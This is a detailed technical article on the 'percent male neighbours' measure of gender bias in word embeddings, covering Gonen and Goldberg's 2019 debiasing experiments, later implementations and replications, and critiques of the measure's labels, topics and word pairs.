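| nutritionist | −0.15 | female | 0.52 | 0.50 |
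| teacher | −0.08 | female | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| librarian | −0.17 | female | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| hairdresser | −0.28 | female | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| surgeon | 0.09 | male | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Before debiasing, the ten nearest neighbours are the first ten words in the table. Two of them, "physician" and "paramedic", are male, so the PMN is 20%. Hard Debias moves "surgeon" closer and "hairdresser" further away, so "surgeon" replaces "hairdresser" among the ten and the PMN rises to 30%.

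Debiasing changes the projection bias of "nurse" from −0.25 to exactly zero, but seven in ten of its neighbours are still female words, down from eight.

### From one word to a whole embedding

A PMN of 30% for "nurse" says little about the embedding as a whole. To get a verdict on the embedding, Gonen and Goldberg compute the score for many words and check whether it still follows the original bias. They do this once for the reduced vocabulary and once for a list of professions. If $b_w$ is the original bias of a word and $m_w$ its number of male neighbours in the embedding under test, the Pearson correlation is

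$$r = \frac{\sum_w (b_w - \bar b)(m_w - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_w (b_w - \bar b)^2 \; \sum_w (m_w - \bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar b$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all the words. A value near 1 means that words which used to lean male still have many male neighbours, and words which used to lean female still have few. A value near 0 means that there is no such linear relationship left.

The baseline is the correlation between the two measures in the original embedding, which is already well below 1. For the Google News vectors, $r$ was 0.74 before Hard Debias and 0.69 after it.

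Gonen and Goldberg report correlations, not an average percentage of male neighbours, and Gonen's (2022) lecture slides, *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, also give only correlations. This is sensible, since male and female leanings would cancel in an average. But a correlation doesn't show how lopsided the neighbourhoods are. Suppose three words have 10, 50 and 90 male neighbours out of 100 before debiasing, and 46, 50 and 54 afterwards. The correlation with the original bias would be the same, even though the neighbourhoods are now close to balanced. Readers therefore also need the counts, which Gonen and Goldberg plot for a selection of professions.

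### The PMN function in Fair Embedding Engine

Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar (2020) use the name "Percent Male Neighbours" (PMN) in *Fair Embedding Engine*, which describes a Python library for measuring and reducing gender bias in word embeddings. They credit the measure to Gonen and Goldberg (2019). They built the library partly because articles often show different results for the same metric under similar settings, and they wanted a common implementation. However, their PMN function differs from Gonen and Goldberg's calculation in most of its steps.

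| Step | 2019 tests, as rerun in the Hugging Face code | PMN in Fair Embedding Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Frequent lower-case words, with an option to exclude gendered ones | Every word in the embedding |
| Source of the labels | Original embedding | Embedding under test |
| Neutral category | None | None |
| Number of neighbours | 100 | 100 by default |
| The target word itself | Left out | Counted |
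| Result for a list of words | Correlation with original bias | Average percentage |

The function in Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.pmn* takes the dot product of the target word's vector with every vector in the embedding and keeps the 100 words with the highest results. It counts a neighbour as male if its dot product with the gender direction is below zero, so the direction has to point from male to female. A user who supplies "he" minus "she" would get the percentage of female neighbours instead.

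When all vectors have length 1, the top result is the target word itself, with a cosine of 1. It takes one of the 100 places, which changes the score by at most one percentage point. With ten neighbours, the error could reach ten points. Including the target word looks like an oversight, because the neighbour report in the same library, Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.reports.biased_neighbours*, fetches one extra word and drops the first.

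The missing vocabulary filter matters more. Words like "mother" and "woman" stay in the count, so some of the female neighbours of "nurse" are female by definition. The neighbourhood also covers a much smaller region in a larger vocabulary. For Google News, 100 neighbours are about 0.4% of the words in Gonen and Goldberg's reduced vocabulary, but about 0.003% of the three million entries in the full embedding. The library and the 2019 procedure can therefore give different PMNs for the same word in the same embedding.

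The source of the labels causes the most trouble. The function works for an original embedding because the embedding under test is also the right source of labels. After Hard Debias, however, the neutral neighbours have no component along the deleted direction. With exact arithmetic, their dot products would all be zero, and the function would count them all as female because it counts a word as male only if its dot product is below zero. "Nurse" and "captain" would both get a PMN of 0% if all their neighbours were neutral.

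Computers round their results, so in practice the dot products are tiny positive or negative numbers whose signs are close to noise. If the signs behaved like independent coin tosses, about 95% of words would score between 40% and 60%, regardless of which words surrounded them. A reader could easily conclude from those scores that Hard Debias had balanced the neighbourhoods, when in fact the gender labels being counted were no longer meaningful.

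Supplying the original gender direction doesn't solve this, because the function still applies it to the debiased vectors and has no argument for a second embedding. To reproduce the 2019 measure, a user would have to save the sign of every word's projection before debiasing and look up the neighbours' signs afterwards. The problem is milder for GN-GloVe, because its neutral words usually keep part of their projection. Their signs still carry some information, but a change in the score could come from new labels as well as from new neighbours.

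When a user passes a list of words, the function returns the mean of their scores. If "nurse" has 10% male neighbours and "captain" has 90%, the result is 50%, the same as for two words that each have 50%, even when the labels are correct. Averaging each word's distance from 50% would give 40 points for "nurse" and "captain" and 0 for the other pair. However, 50% is the right neutral value only if about half the vocabulary leans male.

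### The difference count, and other uses of the name

Ding and colleagues, whose debiasing method relies on causal inference, describe the neighbour measure as a difference: the number of male neighbours minus the number of female ones. Every neighbour has one of the two labels, so a word with $m$ male neighbours out of $k$ has a difference of

$$m - (k - m) = 2m - k$$

With 100 neighbours, a PMN of 30% becomes −40 when expressed as the number of male neighbours minus the number of female neighbours. This difference is conveniently zero for an even split, but it contains the same information as the percentage. It also has the same correlation with the original bias, because doubling all the counts and subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Ding and colleagues refer to percentages in their experiments.

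They describe the test on professions as a correlation between the neighbour measure before and after debiasing. For the original GloVe vectors, the two would be identical and the correlation would be 1, but their table gives 0.82. They seem to have correlated the counts with the original projection instead, as Gonen and Goldberg did.

Some papers use similar names for a different test, Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, which checks how well a program can sort the most stereotyped words by gender. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines a "neighborhood metric" as the proportion of a word's nearest neighbours that share its gender lean, but the formula it gives is for the clustering test. *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) reports a "bias by neighbour" of 74.3%, which is a clustering accuracy.

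The clustering test gives one score for a whole set of words, not a separate score for a word such as "nurse". A clustering accuracy of 50% is the best possible result and 100% is the worst, whereas a PMN of 0% is as lopsided as one of 100%.

### Proximity bias and GIPE

The measure counts a word's male neighbours regardless of why they are close to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean strongly male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. The measure still counts "geometry" as a male neighbour of "mathematician".

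Kumar and colleagues tried to count only the neighbours that are close because of gender. They use indirect bias, $\beta$, the share of two words' similarity that disappears when one removes the gender direction. The proximity bias of a word is the share of its $k$ nearest neighbours for which $\beta$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\eta(w) = \frac{|\{v \in N_k(w) : \beta(w,v) > \theta\}|}{k}$$

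They take 100 neighbours and report results for thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. For a debiased embedding, they find the neighbours in that embedding but compute $\beta$ from the original vectors, because $\beta$ between two neutralized words is always zero.

With a threshold of 0.05, only "receptionist", with a $\beta$ of 5.9%, and "hairdresser", with 8.4%, qualify among the original ten neighbours in the invented "nurse" example. The proximity bias is therefore 0.2 before debiasing. It falls to 0.1 afterwards because "hairdresser" has left the list. The other six female neighbours don't count because their cosines with "nurse" would be almost as high without the gender direction.

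This makes proximity bias much stricter than the neighbour count. For two words with equal gender components and a cosine of 0.60, $\beta$ exceeds 0.05 only if both components are larger than about 0.26. At a cosine of 0.40, components of 0.18 are enough. A word whose 100 nearest neighbours are all slightly female can therefore have a PMN of 0% and a proximity bias of zero. The strictness helps with pairs like "mathematician" and "geometry", but like $\beta$, proximity bias misses stereotyped associations outside the gender direction.

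Kumar and colleagues considered scoring a whole embedding by the plain average of $\eta$ over all neutral words. They rejected this because a word can also add to the bias of other words, and the effect isn't always mutual. In GloVe, "nurse" is among the 100 nearest neighbours of "sweetheart", with a $\beta$ above the threshold, but "sweetheart" is not among those of "nurse". So "nurse" raises the proximity bias of "sweetheart" without affecting its own.

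Their Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE) gives such words more weight:

$$\text{GIPE} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\,\eta(w_i)}{\sum_i \gamma_i}, \qquad \gamma_i = 1 + \frac{\text{number of lists with } w_i \text{ where } \beta > \theta}{\epsilon + \text{number of lists with } w_i}$$

The "lists" are the neighbour lists of the other words, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. A word that appears on 40 lists, 20 of them with a high $\beta$, has a weight of about 1.5. If that word has a proximity bias of 0.4, and a second word has a proximity bias of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the GIPE of the two is $(0.6 + 0.1)/2.5 = 0.28$, while the plain average is 0.25. All weights lie between 1 and 2, so GIPE is always between half and twice the plain average.

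GIPE ranges from 0 to 1. Male and female neighbourhoods can cancel out in an average PMN, but both raise GIPE, as with "nurse", which has female neighbours, and "captain", which has male ones. The score depends heavily on the threshold. For the same original GloVe vectors, Kumar and colleagues report a GIPE of 0.115 at a threshold of 0.03 and 0.015 at 0.07, so two GIPE scores are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

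## The experiments of Gonen and Goldberg

Percent male neighbours comes from a paper that Gonen and Goldberg presented at a computational linguistics conference in Minneapolis in June 2019. The "lipstick on a pig" in its title refers to a cosmetic change that leaves the thing underneath as it was. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". Most of the association therefore remains even when setting the word's projection onto that direction to zero makes it unmeasurable there.

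Gonen and Goldberg call the 2016 paper on Hard Debias "extensive, thoughtful, rigorous and well executed". They credit it with bringing bias in word embeddings to researchers' attention and accept that its method perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words. They also think GN-GloVe was right to tackle bias during training instead of afterwards. But they object that both methods, and the results reported for them, depend on defining bias as a word's projection onto the gender direction.

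### The set-up

Gonen and Goldberg compared the Google News vectors before and after Hard Debias, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe. They used the filtered vocabularies of 26,189 and 47,698 words in every test except WEAT. In four of their five tests, they measured each word's stereotype by its original projection on "he" minus "she".

| Test | Google News, original | After Hard Debias | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
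|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of male neighbours with original bias, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Every figure falls after debiasing, but the accuracies stay well above 50% and the correlations well above zero, the values that would indicate no recoverable gender information. Neither debiased embedding is better on every test, since GN-GloVe has the lower clustering accuracy and Hard Debias has the lower figures in the other three rows.

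Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they dropped the last coordinate of the GN-GloVe vectors, where the method deliberately stores gender. Keeping it would make the tests unfair. Wang and colleagues later clustered GN-GloVe with and without it. For the 1,000 most biased words of each gender, accuracy was 99.9% with the coordinate and 88.5% without it. For 500 of each, as in the 2019 test, it was 100% and 99.7%. So removing the coordinate can lower accuracy, but most of the gender information is elsewhere in the vector.

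### Clustering the most biased words

For the first test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female-leaning and the 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding. In the Google News vectors, the female list runs from words such as "petite", "bra" and "sassy" to "sew" and "diets". The male list runs from "rookie", "burly" and "hero" to "teammates" and "knee surgery".

They then ran k-means, a method that sorts vectors into groups without using labels. With two groups, it starts from two provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The accuracy is the share of words placed in the group that matches their original lean. After Hard Debias, 75 of the 1,000 words were in the wrong group, up from one. For GN-GloVe, the number rose from none to 144.

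These words are the extremes, making up about 4% of the filtered Google News vocabulary and 2% of the GloVe one, so the test doesn't measure how well weakly stereotyped words still group together. Topic also complicates the test, because several of the male words quoted above come from sports reporting and several of the female ones concern clothing or the body. A program that separated sport from fashion would do well on it. *The SAME score* (2022), which proposes another cosine-based bias measure, likewise objects that the groups may reflect other relations, such as types of occupation, that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes. It concludes that the 2019 results are not evidence against cosine-based measures.

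That objection is hard to rule out in the clustering test. It matters less for the practical worry about discrimination, because a hiring program that ranks applicants higher for sporting vocabulary may well rank men higher, whatever one calls the cluster.

Other researchers have repeated the clustering test after Hard Debias, with very different results. Wang and colleagues used word2vec and GloVe vectors. Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, tried to reproduce the GloVe figures. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, tested six Dutch embeddings, with "man" and "vrouw" (woman) as the gender pair because the Dutch word for "she" can also mean "they". All three studies clustered 500 words of each gender.

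| Source | Embedding | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | Google News word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 62.1% |
| Aekula and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 80.2% |
| Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis | Five Dutch embeddings | 99.8–100% | 99.5–100% |
| Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis | Dutch FastText | 61.1% | 60.5% |

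Aekula and colleagues could not tell whether Wang and colleagues had scaled the vectors to length 1, or which random starting point they had used for k-means, and both choices affect the outcome. Aekula and colleagues tried several combinations, and their best result was still 80.2%, compared with 62.1% in the earlier paper. The 92.5% is therefore a result for one set of vectors and one way of running the test. The words remain separable to some degree in all these runs, but that degree ranges from slight to almost perfect.

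Low clustering accuracy wouldn't prove that the bias is gone, either. In *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph (2020) suspected that the clusters survive because earlier methods remove the wrong direction, not the one along which biased words vary most. They took the 1,000 most biased words of each gender in GloVe, found the direction in which these words varied most, and removed it. Clustering accuracy dropped to 53%, close to chance, but a classifier could still recover the words' original lean with 80% accuracy, and the correlation for professions was 0.74. With only two groups, k-means mostly splits words along their largest difference, so removing that difference can lower clustering accuracy while leaving much of the gender information in place.

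### Neighbour counts

The second test measures the correlation between male-neighbour counts and original bias across the whole filtered vocabulary, so it avoids the problem of extreme words. The correlation fell by 0.055 after Hard Debias and was 0.037 lower for GN-GloVe than for ordinary GloVe.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Original bias accounted for 55% of the variation in neighbour counts in the Google News vectors before Hard Debias and 47% afterwards. For GloVe and GN-GloVe, the shares were 60% and 54%. Most of the relationship remained, as one would expect if debiasing barely changes the similarities between neutral words.

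The result for professions is less clear-cut. Hard Debias reduced the share from 56% to 37%, a loss of about a third, while GN-GloVe's 63% was close to the 67% for ordinary GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg write that words with an implicit gender, such as "receptionist" and "captain", still tend to group together "similar as for non-debiased word embeddings". That is a reasonable description of GN-GloVe, but it is too strong for professions after Hard Debias, even though a correlation of 0.606 is still substantial.

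Gonen and Goldberg give p-values of zero for the vocabulary and below $10^{-30}$ for the professions. These only rule out a correlation of exactly zero, which nobody would expect in a test with this many words. They are also somewhat too small, because similar words share many neighbours and so are not independent observations.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that Hard Debias reduced the correlation more, from 0.884 to 0.693, in a much smaller embedding trained on Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. That embedding had 1,312 words, so a word's 100 nearest neighbours made up about a thirteenth of the vocabulary, and the count is a much less local measure than in the Google News vectors.

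### First names and stereotyped topics

For the third kind of test, Gonen and Goldberg repeated three WEAT comparisons from Caliskan and colleagues: career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. They used first names such as "Amy" and "John" in all three. The original mathematics and science comparisons had used words like "brother" and "sister", which Gonen and Goldberg say the debiasing methods already handle well.

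For Hard Debias, this follows from the equalize step, which gives "brother" and "sister" the same association with every neutral word. Names are a harder test. Hard Debias removes the component of words like "salary" and "marriage" along the gender direction, so any difference in their similarity to "Amy" and "John" must come from the other dimensions. A significant result is therefore direct evidence that gender information remains outside that direction.

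All three associations were significant for both methods. For Hard Debias, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. A p-value of 0.000077 corresponds to one of the 12,870 possible regroupings, and 0.0467 to about 600. The 0.0467 result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05 and would not meet it after a correction for running three tests. Gonen gives all the p-values as below 0.0005 in her 2022 lecture slides, which does not match the paper.

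Gonen and Goldberg report no effect sizes and no results for the original embeddings, so we can't tell from their figures how much debiasing changed the associations. Wang and colleagues reported both, using nearly the same lists of names. Their effect sizes are as follows.

| Association with male and female names | word2vec | word2vec after Hard Debias | GloVe | GloVe after Hard Debias | GN-GloVe |
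|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

The association of names with career and family hardly changed in any of them, which supports Gonen and Goldberg. The results for mathematics and science are more mixed. Hard Debias nearly halved the science association in word2vec and almost eliminated both associations in GloVe. In GN-GloVe, the mathematics association was more than twice as large as in ordinary GloVe, where it was not significant (p = 0.14). The modified training seems to have introduced or strengthened this association, which is arguably worse than failing to remove it. The significant 2019 result for GN-GloVe and mathematics is therefore probably not leftover bias.

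The Dutch experiments also suggest that names are harder to debias than other gendered words. In the career and family test, which used names, Hard Debias changed the effect size by less than 0.1 in five of the six embeddings. In the mathematics and arts test, which used words like "grandpa" and "grandma", it reduced the effect size by 0.22 to 1.04. The two tests also differ in topic, so names may not account for the whole difference. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis suggest that names may carry gender in a different part of the embedding.

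### Predicting the gender of unseen words

The last experiment tested whether a classifier could learn the original gender bias from some words and predict it for others. Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 most female-leaning and 2,500 most male-leaning words and trained the classifier on 500 random words from each group. The classifier then predicted the original lean of the remaining 4,000 words from their debiased vectors alone.

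They used a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores a new vector $x$ by comparing it with the training vectors $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x-x_i\|^2} + b$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a male training word and −1 for a female one. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$, while $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training word's influence fades with distance. A positive score means "male". Each prediction therefore resembles a neighbour count with learned weights, in which nearby training words count most.

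On the Google News vectors, the classifier made about 70 mistakes in 4,000 words before Hard Debias and about 445 afterwards. It made about 54 with GloVe and 139 with GN-GloVe. Although Hard Debias increased the errors more than sixfold, the classifier still got eight out of nine words right, and that accuracy is what matters to someone who wants to keep gender out of a decision.

This test again leaves out the middle of the vocabulary. The 5,000 words are 19% of the filtered Google News words and about 10% of the GloVe ones. Accuracy would presumably be lower for words with a weak lean, but the label means little for many of those. The classifier also needs 1,000 correct labels, which come from the original embedding. Someone with only the debiased vectors would have to get such labels elsewhere, and past hiring decisions could supply something similar.

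### The résumé argument

Biased embeddings became famous through analogies and associations with words like "he" and "girl". Gonen and Goldberg call these nice "party tricks" and think discrimination is more likely to arise when a program, such as one that screens résumés, links one stereotyped word to another.

Suppose an employer's past recruiters favoured men, and the employer removes names and gender from the old applications before training a classifier on them. If successful applicants often mentioned "captain", the classifier will learn to score applications containing that word higher. Because it receives each word as a vector, it will also tend to give higher scores for words close to "captain", including words that never appeared in the old applications. Hard Debias leaves most of these neighbours in place. If they are mostly male-leaning, new male applicants gain an advantage,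 even though the classifier has no information about anyone's gender.

The experiment with the 4,000 unseen words supports one step of this argument by showing that a classifier can generalize from some stereotyped words to others after debiasing. But that classifier was trained on gender labels. A hiring classifier learns from acceptances and rejections, and will use stereotyped vocabulary only as far as it helps to predict them. Gonen and Goldberg did not test any résumés, and wrote cautiously that such classifiers "would have ample opportunities" to pick up on these cues.

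Something similar had already happened at Amazon. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) relays a Reuters report that the company had trained a recruitment tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and favoured words like "executed" and "captured", which male engineers apparently used more often. Amazon's team tried to stop this, decided it could not prevent the tool from finding new ways to discriminate, and reportedly ended the project at the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool. The case shows that a program can learn to discriminate on the basis of ordinary verbs, but Meyer does not say that the tool used word embeddings.

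Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested whether Hard Debias hides an applicant's gender. They matched 174,000 men's résumés from US technology firms with 174,000 women's résumés of similar experience, education and skills, and removed names, hobbies and words like "waitress". A simple classifier using word2vec vectors then ranked a woman's résumé as more likely to be from a woman than a man's résumé 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With Hard Debias, the figure was 67%.

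This supports Gonen and Goldberg's claim that the cues survive, though the cues were fairly weak to begin with in this representation. A more advanced language model reached 82% on the same résumés, so word vectors were not the main source of the leak. The experiment measured only whether gender could be predicted, not whether a screening program would make different decisions with debiased vectors.

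### From two methods to all methods

After testing two debiasing methods, Gonen and Goldberg conclude that existing techniques "should not be trusted for providing gender-neutral modeling". A footnote mentions a third method, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, which uses adversarial training, in which one program is trained to predict a word's gender projection from its vector while another adjusts the vectors to prevent this. Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results because this method also targets the projection, but they state that they had not checked.

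Kenna tested adversarial debiasing on the small *Metamorphosis* embedding, and the results differed from those of Hard Debias. Clustering accuracy was 66% after adversarial debiasing, compared with 88.9% after Hard Debias and 99.4% originally. The correlation between neighbour counts and original bias was 0.431, compared with 0.693 after Hard Debias. So a method that targets the gender direction can still change much more than that direction.

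Relying heavily on this result would be a mistake. One short novel provides very little evidence about what most words mean, and Kenna adapted the method to retrain the vectors themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues learned a single transformation of the finished embedding. Kenna also reports no test of whether the vectors were still useful. This omission is serious because replacing every vector with random numbers would bring clustering accuracy close to 50% and the neighbour correlation close to zero.

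## What the neighbour count does and does not measure

Percent male neighbours (PMN) depends on which words lie close to the target word and which of those the original embedding labels as male. Words can be close for reasons unrelated to gender, and the labels can change when researchers define gender with a different pair of words. In some languages, grammar alone would produce male and female neighbourhoods.

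### Circular labels

Gonen and Goldberg label each neighbour by its projection on "he" minus "she", and correlate the number of male neighbours with the target word's own projection on the same direction. But similar vectors tend to have similar projections on any direction, so some correlation would appear even if the direction had no connection with gender.

To see how much, take two vectors at an angle of $\theta$ and draw a direction at random. The chance that both projections have the same sign is

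$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so the chance that two words share a label is two in three. If a word has 100 neighbours at that distance, about 67 of them will share its label on average, whatever the label stands for.

A correlation follows in the same way. Suppose a word has a cosine of $s$ with each of its many neighbours, and the neighbours have a cosine of $r$ with one another. Over random directions, the correlation between the word's projection and its neighbours' average projection is $s/\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.71 when both cosines are 0.5. Counting labels instead of averaging projections lowers it only slightly. Gonen and Goldberg reported correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 for the original embeddings, so geometry alone could account for most of them.

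This estimate is rough because the cosines are guesses and real word vectors point in some directions more than others. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.13 between randomly chosen words in the Google News vectors. Evenly spread vectors would average zero.

A proper control would be to label the vocabulary by random directions, repeat the neighbour count, and check how much higher the correlation is for gender. No published study appears to have done this. The closest check is by Van der Togt and colleagues, who also computed a direction from random word pairs and found no gender words at either end. That supports the gender direction but doesn't test the neighbour count.

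The circularity is less of a problem for Gonen and Goldberg's conclusion that Hard Debias leaves stereotyped words grouped much as before. The small fall in the correlation, from 0.74 to 0.69, is good evidence for that conclusion. But the result is less surprising than it looks, because if debiasing barely changes the similarities between words, the correlation will stay high for gender and for any other property that similar words share.

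The labels do not determine the result in advance either. For professions in GloVe, *Shielded Representations* reports a correlation of 0.852 before debiasing, 0.73 after an earlier method called INLP, and 0.598 after the paper's own method. Both methods repeatedly search the vectors for gender information and remove it. But as with Kenna's results, damage to the vectors could explain part of the drop.

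*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) checks for such damage using randomly chosen words, whose neighbours a well-targeted method should not change. INLP changed 43 of 120 neighbours, while the paper's own method, which removes a single direction, changed only 8. If INLP was as disruptive in the experiment on professions, some of the fall to 0.73 came from changes unrelated to gender.

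Using labels from people would avoid the circularity. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, describes the neighbour measure as if Gonen and Goldberg had used such labels, though they did not.

Zhang and colleagues compared the neighbour count with an outside standard, using 58 words from the Bem Sex Role Inventory. This is a 1974 list of traits that Americans considered desirable in men, such as "assertive", or in women, such as "compassionate". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With "she" and "he" as the gender pair, the neighbour count scored 0.27, which means it put roughly 64% of the words on the expected side. The plain projection scored 0.35. So the count agrees only weakly with these stereotypes, and no better than the measure it was meant to improve on. However, the list is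 half a century old, and personality traits may be harder to classify than professions.

### Topic and gender

The sporting terms that complicate the clustering test also affect the neighbour count. Words about sport lie close to one another, and most of them lean male, so the count can't show whether "rookie" has male neighbours because of a stereotype or because it is a sporting term.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted pairs like "mathematician" and "geometry" to stay close, and one stated goal of Hard Debias was to keep meaningful associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. An embedding that meets this goal will keep "footballer" near other football words, most of which lean male, so "footballer" will have a high PMN. To bring it down to 50%, a debiasing method would have to replace many of those neighbours with female-leaning words from elsewhere,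 which directly conflicts with the goal of keeping those associations.

A test with animal names also suggests that topic can outweigh gender. Zhang and colleagues took 13 pairs such as "hen" and "rooster" and checked whether each measure assigned the right sex to each name. With "she" and "he", the projection got 20 of the 26 names right and the neighbour count got 17. With "woman" and "man", the neighbour count classified "bull" as female. The test is slightly unfair to the neighbour count, which ignores neighbours that are gendered by definition. The remaining neighbours of "bull" are presumably other animals and farming words, and whether they lean male or female is weak evidence of a bull's sex.

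*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) and *The SAME score* both suggest that the groups left after debiasing might simply be types of occupation. Gonen and Goldberg's test on professions reduces the problem somewhat, since it scores only job titles. But "footballer" and "hairdresser" still belong to different topics. A stricter test would compare words within one field, for instance by checking whether "nurse" has more female neighbours than "paramedic" and whether the gap shrinks after debiasing.

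Topic and gender can't be separated completely. Football vocabulary, for example, leans male partly because newspapers write mostly about men's football. The objection is strongest against reading a single word's PMN as the amount of prejudice attached to it.

### What a neutral neighbourhood would look like

Researchers who propose new debiasing methods have had to decide which neighbours a word should keep. Kumar and colleagues aim to move a profession's neighbours down the list if they are close because of gender, while keeping those that are close for legitimate reasons. Their method mostly achieved this in the examples they chose, though "businesswoman" and "heiress" remained close to "socialite".

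*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) applies a similar standard to "nurse". In the original word2vec vectors, the word's neighbours include "prostitute", "seamstress" and "schoolteacher". After Hard Debias, "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper" remain. The paper's own method instead puts "clinic", "hospital" and "patient" among the top 20, which it presents as the better neighbourhood.

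Most people would agree that "prostitute" should not be a neighbour of "nurse". "Schoolteacher" is less clear, because nurses and schoolteachers both have qualifications, public employers and people in their care. "Clinic" and "patient" are related to nursing but are not jobs, so a program that looks for similar jobs might do worse with them as neighbours. A neighbourhood of medical words could also still have a low PMN if those words lean female in the original embedding, and the measure would then count the paper's recommended list as biased.

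*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) argues more cautiously that indirect stereotypes are undesirable only in aggregate. No single neighbour of "nurse" needs to be removed, but it is a problem if female-leaning jobs as a group are close to one another and to words about the home. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer Gonen and Goldberg's correlation to the scores of individual words.

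The 50% figure also needs justification. If 65% of a vocabulary leaned female, a word with randomly chosen neighbours would have a PMN of about 35%, even without any stereotype. Zhang and colleagues computed neighbour scores for 48,088 frequent words in the Google News vectors, using ten different gender pairs. Their scores convert to an average PMN of 51.9%, which is reassuringly close to 50%, though the average could still hide a lean for particular pairs.

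PMN varies widely in the same data. Its standard deviation was about 22 percentage points, so scores of 30% or 70% are not unusual in this vocabulary. If "nurse" has 30% male neighbours, it is about one standard deviation below the average. Whether that is a large difference depends on how similar words score.

Schröder and colleagues distinguish skew from stereotype. A set of words is skewed if it leans towards one gender on average, and stereotyped if some of its words lean one way and others lean the other way. An average PMN measures skew and can miss stereotypes entirely. Gonen and Goldberg's correlation detects stereotypes but not skew, because subtracting the averages removes any lean that all the words share. If every profession in a debiased embedding had 80% male neighbours, the embedding would have no stereotype in this sense, but few people would call it neutral.

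### Which words define gender

The neighbour measure uses a specific gender direction to label neighbours, though not to find them, so Wang and colleagues' description of it as not relying on one is only partly true. To find out how much the choice of direction matters, Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten gender pairs from the 2016 paper on Hard Debias, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy". They tested the neighbour count, the projection, and RIPA, a variant of the projection that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed.

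| Test on professions | Projection | RIPA | Neighbour count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on male or female across ten pairs (kappa) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Changes of pair that moved a score by at least one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
| Agreement between a pair and its capitalized form, such as "She" and "He" (kappa) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreement between singular and plural (kappa) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

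Fewer than 15% of the professions stayed on the same side for all ten pairs under the neighbour count (PMN), compared with about a quarter under the other two measures. A word with 49 male neighbours needs only two more to switch sides, so some of these reversals mean little. The shifts in the second row are harder to dismiss, because most changes of pair moved a profession's PMN by at least one standard deviation, or about 22 percentage points.

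The cause is how much the ten directions differ. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, which is very high compared with the average of zero for differences between random words, but still means an angle of 60°. By the formula for random directions, two directions 60° apart would give opposite labels to about a third of evenly spread vectors. Similar words also tend to change labels together, so a whole neighbourhood can switch from mostly female to mostly male.

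The neighbour count is more consistent than projection across different forms of the target word. Projection on "she" and "he" classes "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female, which makes no sense as a description of stereotypes. Different forms of a word share many neighbours, so their counts agree more often.

One can reply that "gal" and "guy" are an unlikely choice for defining gender. Zhang and colleagues found that neutral opposites such as "she" and "he" are the most robust. Gonen and Goldberg used those, and kept the same labels before and after debiasing, so a change of pair can't explain a change in the correlation. The dependence of PMN on the word pair matters more for anyone who reports the PMN of "nurse" as a fact about nursing.

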